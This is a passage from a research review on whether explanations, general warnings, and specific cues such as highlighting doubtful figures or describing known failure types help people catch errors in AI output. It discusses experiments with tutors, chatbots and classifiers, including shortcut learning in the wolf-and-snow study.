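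In one round of the study, the researchers tested attention by hiding a line in an explanation that told readers to choose the clearly incorrect option. Of the people who later passed an ordinary attention test in the final questionnaire, 87% failed this hidden one. The researchers had expected it to catch a few careless people. Across the study, people made their final decision within five seconds of seeing the AI's prediction in 44.8% of cases.

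People probably ignore explanations less often than the 87% figure implies. The test came in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Some participants may also have read the instruction and refused to follow it because it told them to give an answer they knew was wrong. Canfield and colleagues had to drop a similar check from their phishing study because participants found it suspicious.

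Still, the timing data fit the idea that people read an explanation when they expect to learn something from it. Participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, and they weren't lazy in general. Those who decided within two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people decide quickly when a case is easy.

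The habit becomes a problem when the reader and the AI share a mistake. A student who already believes that a p-value is the probability that the drug does nothing will find the tutor's explanation unsurprising and have little reason to read it closely. Students who share the mistake therefore pay the least attention to the flaw, and the explanation reinforces their belief.

Reading more did not reliably help either. Participants spent about four times as long on their final decision with a written explanation as with none, which suggests that many of them were reading it. The flaw here was a bad prediction by the model, and the explanation gave people a chance to see that the prediction rested on the wrong data. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who saw written explanations switched to the AI's prediction 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was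 wrong. The text seems to have persuaded them while barely helping them tell good predictions from bad ones. People with AI experience did better, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically, so the differences are suggestive at most.

Kim and colleagues' data are harder to interpret on this point. When Theta was wrong and gave no source links, people spent 53 seconds on a question without an explanation and 63 seconds with one. Ten seconds is too short to read a paragraph of over a hundred words, but people did not necessarily skim, because those who got no explanation were much more likely to write a follow-up question for Theta. The time they spent writing could have offset the time that others spent reading.

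Records of on-screen activity can be misleading for a similar reason. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people completed three tasks with a chatbot that the researchers had primed with plausible misinformation. Software recorded their mouse and keyboard activity. Users who relied heavily on the misinformation typically went back to the chatbot's responses often, which could be mistaken for careful checking. They may have been returning to the text to use it rather than to check it.

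Even opening a source does not always lead to the right answer. In the experiment with Theta, half of the responses came with three links, which the researchers found to be relevant and mostly accurate. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who ignored the links. The clicks probably helped, though people who click may also be more careful. Those who clicked and still answered incorrectly had often opened a source that could have corrected the mistake. They may not have found the relevant passage, or may have been looking for confirmation.

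### Feeling sure afterwards

Someone who misses a flaw on first reading could still catch it later, if they remain unsure enough to ask or check. Explanations seem to make this less likely. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no links, participants' average confidence in their own answer was 4.9 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.5 with one. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question was 65% without an explanation and 28% with one. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because some of the questions would only have been requests for an explanation. But others challenged the answer directly. For example, one participant pointed out that 213 isn't two-thirds of 430.

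*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), a paper on software development, describes Shaw and Nave's finding that what they call cognitive surrender raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, using neither intuition nor careful reasoning. The paper contrasts this with handing a specific task to a tool such as a spell-checker, which can be a rational way to save effort. It applies the finding to programming teams, who may believe they understand their software better than they do and discover the gap only when something breaks.

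Glenberg and colleagues found much the same in 1982 among readers who missed a contradiction in a text but felt they had understood it. Those readers had only the text to judge by. A chatbot user can ask another question within seconds, but has to feel some doubt before thinking to ask.

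## Do general warnings help people catch errors in AI output?

General warnings about AI errors help people in some experiments and make no detectable difference in others. The gains are usually modest and appear mostly in tasks where people can check the output themselves. Several studies measured whether people changed a diagnosis or agreed with an article, rather than whether they caught errors, so some results that seem to conflict concern different outcomes.

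### Output that people can check

Nahar and colleagues report one of the clearest benefits of general warnings. Their participants rated the accuracy of genuine and fabricated answers, and half of them saw a tag on every answer warning that it might be inaccurate. One question asked what color the sun is from space. The genuine answer said white, a minor fabrication said pale violet, and a major one said neon green and called the color a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

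| Type of answer | Accuracy rating without the tag (1 to 5) | Accuracy rating with the tag | Fabrications detected without the tag | Fabrications detected with the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

People who saw the tag rated fabricated answers lower than people who didn't, but rated genuine answers about the same. The average rating gap between genuine answers and minor fabrications grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and the gap for major fabrications grew from 1.42 to 1.70. The tag therefore helped people distinguish fabricated answers from genuine ones, but only slightly. It accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings of minor fabrications and 2% for major ones, and people who saw it still missed more than two-thirds of the minor fabrications.

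Both groups had to rate accuracy, so the experiment measures the effect of a warning on people who are already judging whether answers are true. The effect might be larger for people who aren't thinking about accuracy, because they have more room to improve, or smaller, because nothing makes them stop and judge each answer.

Participants could like, dislike or share each answer before rating it, so these reactions may have been less deliberate than the ratings. Those who saw the tag disliked more of the fabricated answers but no more of the genuine ones. They still liked and shared fabricated answers as often as everyone else. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people like and share things for reasons other than accuracy.

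In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people had to act on an AI's advice. Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the more common color showed whether the patient was ill. After practicing this rule, most participants classified 60 samples that an AI had labeled "positive" or "negative", then 25 more without the AI.

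The AI was wrong about ten of the 60 samples, all of which had the same 60–40 mix of colors. The table shows how often people misclassified samples with that mix.

| What people read about the AI | Errors while the AI gave the wrong label | Errors later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
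| Experiment 1: 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, but no AI labels at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment gave people an error rate, which is more informative than a general warning. People who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than those who read nothing about accuracy, although the difference was significant only in the second half of the trials with the AI. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error rather than accuracy. But people told "20% wrong" and people told "80% correct" did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that the wording matters.

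The second experiment tested a true general warning, which told people that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Warned participants made significantly fewer errors without rejecting more good advice. On samples with the opposite mix of colors, where the AI was right, both groups made errors about 6% of the time. In this experiment too, the warning helped people tell good advice from bad.

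The third experiment gave the same warning to new participants, but this time they followed the wrong labels almost as often as unwarned people did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people once the AI was gone, because the warned group then did about as well as people who had never seen the AI's labels, while the unwarned group did significantly worse. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and they did not differ significantly. Across the second and third experiments, weighted by size, people made errors on about 24% of these samples with a warning and 32% without.

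The warning did surprisingly little in the third experiment, given how easy the task was. People working alone got 96% of these samples right. The cells were clearly visible under the label, and everyone had shown during practice that they knew the rule. Vicente and Matute mention a similar failure in a study by Vered and colleagues, whose participants followed wrong recommendations even though they had read that the AI's advice was not always correct.

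People can also know that an AI makes errors and still miss a particular one. After the second experiment, 93% of warned participants and 82% of unwarned ones said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, though some warned participants may have said so because they had been told to expect errors. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the actual 17%, but they had followed more of its wrong labels than either of the other groups.

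The labels in these experiments came without reasons. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer on advice that included an explanation. They gave 400 people two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered each question alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and then answered again. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was good or bad.

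For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information". A second group saw highlighting on words with high model uncertainty, and a third saw explanations that left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out.

Bo, Wan and Anderson looked only at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. They divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often and so did not distinguish between them.

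On the LSAT questions, the reminder was the only intervention that significantly raised this ratio. People who saw it followed bad advice less often and good advice more often. The highlighting and the missing answers mostly made people follow less advice, good or bad.

The ratio of the two rates can mislead on its own. Suppose people go from following 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice to following 30% and 15%. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. With the reminder, people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, so the improvement was not just a side effect of greater caution.

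Still, the result depends on two LSAT questions and was one of several dozen comparisons, some of which would be significant by chance. The reminder also didn't significantly change people's final accuracy. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

With the jars, the reminder made people move less towards the AI's estimate, but it did not make them better at telling good estimates from bad ones. The difference from the LSAT task makes sense. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it, even if the reader could not have found the answer alone. In the jars, many of the beans were hidden behind others, so nobody could count them to check the AI's figure.

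### Output that people can't easily check

After a warning, people who can't check a claim can only believe it anyway or trust everything from the source less. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found signs of both responses in two experiments with 1,223 American adults, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*.

Participants read a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT generated the article, and the researchers edited it. Participants then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how much they agreed with seven statements about the theory.

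In the first experiment, one group saw ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or agreement. But it appeared after the article, so people could not use it while reading, and they had no chance to check anything before they answered.

Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining why AI text can be biased or false. They trusted AI less than people who read only the article, but agreed with the article's claims about as much.

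For the second experiment, the researchers added invented experts and statistics to the article, such as a professor whose research supposedly showed a 30% increase in innovation. They also gave participants a longer warning beforehand that AI tools can invent statistics, quotes and studies. This was closer to a specific cue than to a general warning, because it named the kind of flaw in the article.

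The longer warning again lowered trust in AI. People also agreed with the article slightly less, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). A correction after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, significantly reduced agreement, but it was not significantly more effective than the warning. When people got both, their agreement did not differ significantly from that of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

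Spearing and colleagues suggest that warned readers were more skeptical but did not know enough economics to find the faults in the article. The correction supplied some of the knowledge they lacked, including common criticisms of the theory. This would explain why the warning and the correction worked best together.

A smaller study had a more encouraging result. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* describes an experiment in which 400 people read either a neutral text or a misleading AI-generated article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Explaining beforehand how AI can mislead reduced both trust in AI and the article's influence. Adding an educational activity made both effects larger, but the article still influenced people's beliefs. These findings are similar to those of Spearing and colleagues, whose second experiment also showed signs of a small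 reduction. Together, they suggest that a detailed warning can somewhat reduce a misleading article's influence, which is more than the one-line disclaimer achieved.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) is the main source for the claim that warnings can do harm. In the study, 131 participants each did one of two tasks. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types after studying examples, without being told the exact rule. Others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated.

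Participants first worked alone. In a later session, they saw labels that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers kept the labels about 90% accurate at the beginning and end of that session but lowered their accuracy in steps to about 45% in the middle.

All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could make some errors. Half also read that human intuition was a useful guide to possible errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The experiment therefore compares a mild general warning with a stronger one, and can't show the effect of either compared with no warning.

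Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic that shows how well people tell two categories apart. A score of 0 means guessing, and higher is better. The AI's labels raised the score by an average of 0.89 in the group with the mild warning and 0.85 in the group told to stay skeptical. The plausible ranges for these figures overlap heavily. The instruction to stay skeptical helped in one of the study's four versions and made no difference or slightly hurt in the other three.

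The d′ scores measure how well people told the pictures or shapes apart. How often people agreed with the labels is a simpler measure of how well they told good advice from bad.

| | Mild warning | Told to stay skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Gap | 39.9 points | 40.9 points |

The two groups performed almost identically, though Peters and Scharlau found that skeptical participants gained a little less from correct labels. This is the only harm with reasonable statistical support. In their summary, they say the instruction worsened performance, but in their discussion they describe no overall change, with a small tendency towards worse performance. The account in the discussion fits the data better.

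The lack of benefit may be partly because the labels came without explanations, so people had no reasoning to check for faults. This can't be the whole reason, because Vicente and Matute's labels had no explanations either, and a warning helped in one of their two tests of it. The studies differed more in how well people could do the task alone. Vicente and Matute's unassisted participants rarely made a mistake, while Peters and Scharlau's had an average d′ of 0.95, which corresponds to roughly two-thirds of the answers right when guessing would give half. If Peters and Scharlau's participants rejected a label, they had to rely on their own judgment, which was less accurate than the AI for most of the session.

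Measuring unaided performance also helps with the circularity problem noted for the code-review studies. But the pattern has exceptions. The warning failed in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, where people were highly capable, and it helped on the LSAT questions, where people got only 36% right alone. A warning seems to be more useful when people are able to check the output, though they still may not act on it.

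### When using the advice less looks like success

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a classroom trial that closely resembles the example of the student with the statistics tutor. The researchers gave students in a university database course a tutor based on GPT-4 for an assignment that earned bonus credit towards their grade. For some students, they instructed the tutor to end each reply with a reminder about its limitations and the need to check. In all, 199 students completed the assignment.

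For the first question, students answered alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The researchers hadn't planned any errors, but the tutor handled this question badly. One of the options was "None of these", and the tutor tended to agree with students who asked whether a particular option was correct. After students used the tutor, their average score fell by 0.10 out of 1, while their average confidence in their answer rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

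Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark, and those who didn't lost 0.14. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students with reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22. Bo, Kumar and colleagues think the reminders may have prompted students to explain their questions more fully.

The reminders may have made students better at recognizing the tutor's bad advice, or just less willing to change an answer. Either could have helped on this question, because the tutor did more harm than good and students who ignored it completely would have lost nothing. Students who saw the reminders did make slightly fewer changes, though this difference could easily be chance. Telling the two explanations apart would have required a question on which the tutor gave good advice.

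The tutor was instructed to write the reminders itself, and that instruction could also have changed the rest of its replies. Adding a fixed notice after the tutor had finished writing would have avoided this problem.

Kıyak and colleagues tested a disclaimer, but their study contained no errors for people to catch. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with signs of two different diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT explained why the other was correct. Students who saw ChatGPT's disclaimer displayed prominently with the feedback changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for students who did not see it.

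The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so a student could switch without making a mistake or refuse without having caught one. An ideal warning might not have changed these decisions. The study is a good measure of how much weight students give to ChatGPT's opinion, but it can't show whether the disclaimer helps them find flaws.

The result is also imprecise, even though the two percentages are nearly equal. Given the margin of error, the disclaimer could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The paper's title says the warnings "fail", which is too strong for a result this uncertain.

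Kıyak and colleagues offer another reason for the lack of effect. The students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, so a disclaimer may have had little trust left to reduce. This is plausible, although low trust doesn't always stop people from following an AI. The database students were also fairly distrustful of chatbots at the start, with an average trust rating of 3.15 out of 7, and still lost marks by taking the tutor's advice.

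The disclaimer might have affected how the medical students thought, even if it did not affect what they decided. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the disclaimer explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). If it is real, a study that counts only changed answers would not detect it.

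### Better discrimination or more suspicion?

Only some of these experiments measured responses to both flawed and sound output, so only they can show whether discrimination improved.

| Experiment | Response to flawed output | Response to sound output | Did discrimination improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Rated it lower | No change | Yes, slightly |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | Followed it less | No change | Yes |
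| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | Little change while using the AI | Little change | No clear sign |
| Bo, Wan and Anderson, LSAT questions | Followed it less | Followed it more | Yes |
| Bo, Wan and Anderson, jars | Gave all advice less weight | Gave all advice less weight | No |
| Peters and Scharlau | Accepted it slightly less | Accepted it slightly less | No |
| Bo, Kumar and colleagues | Lost fewer marks | Not measured | Can't tell |
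| Spearing and colleagues | Little or no change | Not measured | Can't tell |
| Kıyak and colleagues | No clear errors to detect | Not measured | Can't tell |

The results look better than those for news headlines, where a general warning also lowered belief in true stories. When a warning about AI errors changed how people responded to flawed output, they usually still accepted sound output. The main exception is the jars, which were also the material people were least able to check.

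These studies may miss suspicion of sound output, because that output was often easy to recognize as sound. In Vicente and Matute's task, a suspicious person who ignored a correct label and looked at the cells would usually reach the same answer, so the results would not show their suspicion. Critics of inoculation games raised the same issue about true headlines that nobody would doubt.

This objection applies less to the study by Nahar and colleagues. Their participants recognized only 72% of the genuine answers as genuine, so a more suspicious group could easily have recognized fewer. This makes the study better evidence that a general warning can help people tell genuine answers from false ones, at least when the questions are everyday ones and people have been asked to judge accuracy. Nahar and colleagues note that their participants, recruited online and fairly well educated, may have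 been better at this than most people.

A drop in trust is a poor substitute for these measurements. In the studies by Spearing and colleagues, people trusted AI less after a warning but still absorbed most of the article's content. If the researchers had asked only about trust, the warning would have looked successful. It is also unclear whether the warning would have made people believe a sound AI article less, because the studies didn't include one.

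### Are general warnings the weakest option?

In their 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings show "the weakest and most mixed effects" among the approaches they examined. They base this mainly on three of the studies described here, by Kıyak and colleagues, by Spearing and colleagues, and by Bo, Wan and Anderson.

"Mixed" is clearly right, but "weakest" has less support, because those three studies are less negative than the review makes them appear. The medical students had no clear errors to catch. ChatGPT's disclaimer didn't help readers of the economics article, but they saw it only after reading. Bo, Wan and Anderson found that the reminder worked better on the LSAT questions than the two more elaborate interventions they compared it with.

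In that last study, the reminder changed behavior in the right direction on the LSAT questions. It is therefore odd that Blanchard and colleagues describe the study as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior.

The review also leaves out several relevant experiments. The studies by Nahar and colleagues and by Vicente and Matute, and the trial with the database students, lean towards a benefit, while Peters and Scharlau's study leans the other way. Leaving out Nahar and colleagues is reasonable, since the review is about people who use AI to get something done, and those participants were rating answers. But the database students used a tutor that their university provided for a graded assignment, which is just the kind of AI advisor that Blanchard and colleagues set out to study.

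The missing studies make the evidence somewhat more encouraging, but the effects are still not strong. Vicente and Matute's clearest result shrank when they repeated the experiment. The classroom result was not statistically significant and has more than one possible explanation. Nahar and colleagues found a reliable improvement, but it amounted to catching about seven more of every hundred minor fabrications.

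Ranking warnings against the alternatives would require comparing them on the same material, and few researchers have done so. Spearing and colleagues compared a detailed warning with a correction and found no significant difference between them, although only the correction clearly worked. A correction also requires someone to have found the error already, which nobody has done for most AI answers. Several of the database students asked instead for citations or links to course material, and some thought that checking the tutor's accuracy should not be their job.

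## Does it help to know what kind of flaw to look for?

Knowing where an AI system tends to fail, or what kind of fault it may have, can help people catch flaws they would otherwise miss. But once they are suspicious, they still have to work out the right answer, and no one can warn them about a weakness that hasn't been found yet.

Higham and colleagues came close to testing such a cue in their eyewitness study, where they printed the questions about misleading details in red. They could color exactly the affected questions because they had planted the errors themselves. The makers of a statistics tutor couldn't do the same, because they would correct any errors they knew about.

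### Describing where an AI tends to fail

Developers sometimes know which types of case a system handles badly, even if they can't say which answers are wrong. They can't always fix these weaknesses, because fixing one may create another or require data that is expensive to collect. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether it helps to tell users about the weaknesses instead.

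In one study, each of 225 people did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, some people worked alone and some saw an AI's answers. Others saw the AI's answers and, whenever a case belonged to one of two types that the AI handled badly, a short description such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time".

The researchers set the AI's accuracy in advance. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases and three of the ten difficult ones, so the descriptions appeared beside seven of its eight errors. Everyone who saw its answers had read that it was 90% accurate.

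With reviews and birds, people who had the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people who had the AI without descriptions. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the descriptions. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a real benefit.

The clearest sign that knowing the flaw helps came when people tried to tell apart two species of woodpecker. People working alone did fairly well, and people who saw the AI's labels did worse. Those who also read that the AI confused the two species did significantly better than those who saw only the labels. Reading the description seems to have made people more willing to trust their own eyes.

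With the fake reviews, however, people were no more accurate when a review carried a description. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that they didn't know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong. This is a little surprising, because a review was either truthful or deceptive, so anyone who read that the AI was 20% accurate on a type of review could have reversed its answer every time and been right in four cases out of five. Apparently people don't find it natural to use an unreliable adviser this way, or they didn't work out that reversing its answers would help.

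The satellite images left little room for improvement, since people working alone already labeled about 90% of them correctly.

In this study, these descriptions raised overall accuracy in two of the three jobs, and only in comparison with having no AI. People corrected significantly more of the marked errors for just one pair of birds. These results are weaker than Blanchard and colleagues suggest in their review, where they write that the descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance "across three domains". They are right to call specific cues promising and the evidence limited, but the study did not include a general warning, so it doesn't show that specific cues work better than general warnings.

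People can also discover a weakness on their own. One participant who saw no descriptions said the AI was good at the main class of bird but might get the subclass wrong, which was the pattern the researchers had built in.

### Marking doubtful figures

A reader given a description of a type of case must still judge the individual answer. Highlighting goes further by marking the particular words or numbers that may be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. Participants choosing a delivery vehicle had to find out which SUV in each pair had more cargo space relative to its length.

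In a first experiment, which had no highlighting, some people used an ordinary search engine and others used a search tool built on the language model GPT-3.5. In the last task, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for a Toyota 4Runner because it mixed up the figures for seats up and seats down. In that task, 93% of the search engine users chose the right vehicle, compared with 47% of the AI tool users. No one who got a wrong answer from the tool ran another query to check it. Both groups rated their results as equally reliable.

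In the second experiment, 120 new people used an AI tool, and only the coloring of the numbers differed between groups. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text before writing it. One group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw measurements above 50% highlighted in green. A third group saw plain text.

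In the task where the tool tended to make a mistake, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green marks. All three groups did well on the two easier tasks.

The marks also made people more selective about when to check the tool, not just more suspicious of it. Some participants asked the tool for the whole comparison in a single question. Among those with plain text, 19 people did this in both the second and third tasks, and only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question in either. All 19 were right in the second task and wrong in the third. Among those with colored marks, 24 people asked five follow-up questions between them when the tool was right, and 31 people asked 15 when it was likely to be wrong.

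Still, Spatharioti and colleagues set up the experiment so that the marks would be useful. They supplied the tool with the true measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. That first answer was likely to contain a mistake marked in red, and anyone who asked again would probably get the right figure. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake, or make it with high confidence. The researchers acknowledge that a model's probabilities don't always match how often it is right, and that training on people's preferences can make the mismatch worse. They had to use the older GPT-3 for this experiment because GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available.

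So the study shows that people respond to a good cue. It doesn't show how often a chatbot could provide one.

Wording can have a similar effect. In an experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), the AI's explanations opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure the answer is A" or "I am sure the answer is A", depending on the model's internal confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more confidence. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, so length may counteract a tentative opening.

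### Shorter answers and constant doubt

In their second study of learners using an imperfect chatbot, Li and her colleagues had one version of the chatbot give shorter answers and another express uncertainty in every answer.

Learners with the shorter answers were better at detecting errors involving a logical fallacy, but they did not consult other resources more often. This fits the older research, in which readers found contradictions more easily in one paragraph than in three. Shortening an answer makes its sentences easier to compare, but it can't help a beginner recognize a false definition.

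The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but had mixed effects on how much they learned. These expressions of uncertainty accompanied sound and flawed answers alike, so they worked more like a general warning than a specific cue. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make such signals more credible and keep learners engaged even when they stop using the chatbot.

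### What happens to the unmarked parts

Telling people to look for one kind of flaw may make them less likely to notice others. The code-review experiment provides slight evidence of this. When developers looked again for a vulnerability, none reported an ordinary bug they had missed the first time.

Cabrera and colleagues report that people relied more on the AI in cases without a description when they had seen descriptions for other cases. This was sensible in their experiment, because the AI was correct on 95% of the cases without a description. The same habit would be harmful if the developers had overlooked a third weakness, because participants could not have distinguished a case that someone had checked from one that nobody had thought about.

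Green highlighting makes the problem worse because it amounts to a recommendation. Suppose the statistics tutor highlighted its own text by probability and wrote that there is a 3% chance that the drug has no effect. Many people make that mistake in print, and language models learn from what people write, so the tutor could well produce the sentence with high confidence and show it in green. Spatharioti and colleagues did not test a wrong figure given with high confidence, so their results can't show how much damage this would do.

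An incomplete cue can still be useful. Suppose a tutor's answers contain 100 flaws, and a student would notice 15 of them without help. The tutor then marks 60 of the flaws, and the student catches half of those but stops checking anything unmarked. The student now catches 30 flaws instead of 15, but misses about six unmarked ones that they would have caught before. Whether the student is better off depends on how serious those six are.

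Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, ask why designers should show people doubtful statements at all. They had 148 people answer questions using AI-written text. Some versions highlighted the doubtful statements, while others removed them or made them vague enough to be true. People trusted the AI more when the doubtful statements were removed or made vague, and did not think the answers were worse. Do and Geyer measured trust, not whether anyone found an error. Their labels for doubtful statements also came from people who had already checked each fact. Deleting the errors is an easy choice with labels that good. With the less reliable labels a company would have in practice, deletion would remove some true statements and leave some false ones, and users would have less chance to notice either.

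### Wolves, huskies and snow

All these studies tested whether people noticed that the AI's answer was wrong. An explanation can also be useful when the answer is right, if it reveals that the model reached it for a bad reason. Researchers call this a shortcut or a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. For example, one model trained to detect hip fractures relied on which type of scanner had taken the image.

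In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They did not mention snow. Next, the students saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that shows which parts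 of an image counted most towards a prediction, and answered the same questions.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

This is good evidence that an explanation can lead people to a fault nobody has told them about. But the students had some preparation, because they knew about shortcuts from their training and a researcher had just asked them how the classifier worked. Nearly half had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, although they also had other ideas. No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the increase may have come from looking at the photographs again.

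The experiment also lacked a reliable classifier for comparison. If the students had seen explanations of one, some might have noticed a patch of grass and distrusted that classifier too. The results therefore give something like a hit rate, but no false alarm rate.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without training in machine learning. They used a text classifier meant to separate writing about Christianity from writing about atheism, which had learned to rely on things like message headers and authors' names. It scored 94% on text from the same collection but only 57% on religious websites. A cleaned-up version scored lower on the original collection (89%) but higher on the websites (69%), so anyone choosing by the usual accuracy test would have picked the worse one. Online workers who compared explanations of the two were good at choosing the better classifier.

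In a further test, workers marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and its accuracy on the websites improved when the researchers removed those words. These workers had a much more specific task than the students in the wolf experiment, because they knew that some words were bad evidence and only had to identify them. They also didn't need to know any machine learning to see that a stranger's name is weak evidence about religion.

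### An apartment with three bathrooms

Seeing how a model works can also distract people from a strange case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's arithmetic, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prediction.

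Most of the apartments were ordinary, but a few had combinations of features that the model handled badly. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The bathrooms added more than a million dollars to the estimate, though hardly anyone would pay that for a third bathroom in such a small apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's arithmetic corrected at least one such overestimate less well than people who could not. The third experiment used a different procedure and found no such difference.

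The researchers suspected that all the numbers on the screen kept people from noticing the odd layout. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they showed half the participants a message above the two strange apartments: "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." The message also asked them to take this into account.

People who saw the message moved further from the model's inflated prices. Again, among people who did not see the message, those who could see the arithmetic did worse than those who could not, but this difference was no longer significant among people who saw it. The message did not say that the model was wrong, or in which direction, but most people presumably have some idea of what a third bathroom is worth.

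This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the one with wolves, because the participants were trying to price apartments and weren't asked to evaluate the model overall. But they had to say how confident they were in each of its predictions, which may have made some of them warier.

The experiment also suggests a kind of cue that is easier to produce. A designer can write the message without knowing the right price, because a computer can tell that an apartment is unusual by comparing it with the training data. But such messages would sometimes appear beside good predictions, and this experiment can't show what would happen then. The model overpriced both apartments that carried the message, so any extra distrust looked like an improvement.

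### Faults that nobody has thought of

The snow was easy to recognize once an explanation pointed to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the person inspecting a model doesn't know which shortcut to look for. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

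The researchers built models with this kind of fault by adding a signal (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training images in one category. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images it had not placed in that category. They counted a model as faulty if this changed its answer to that category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

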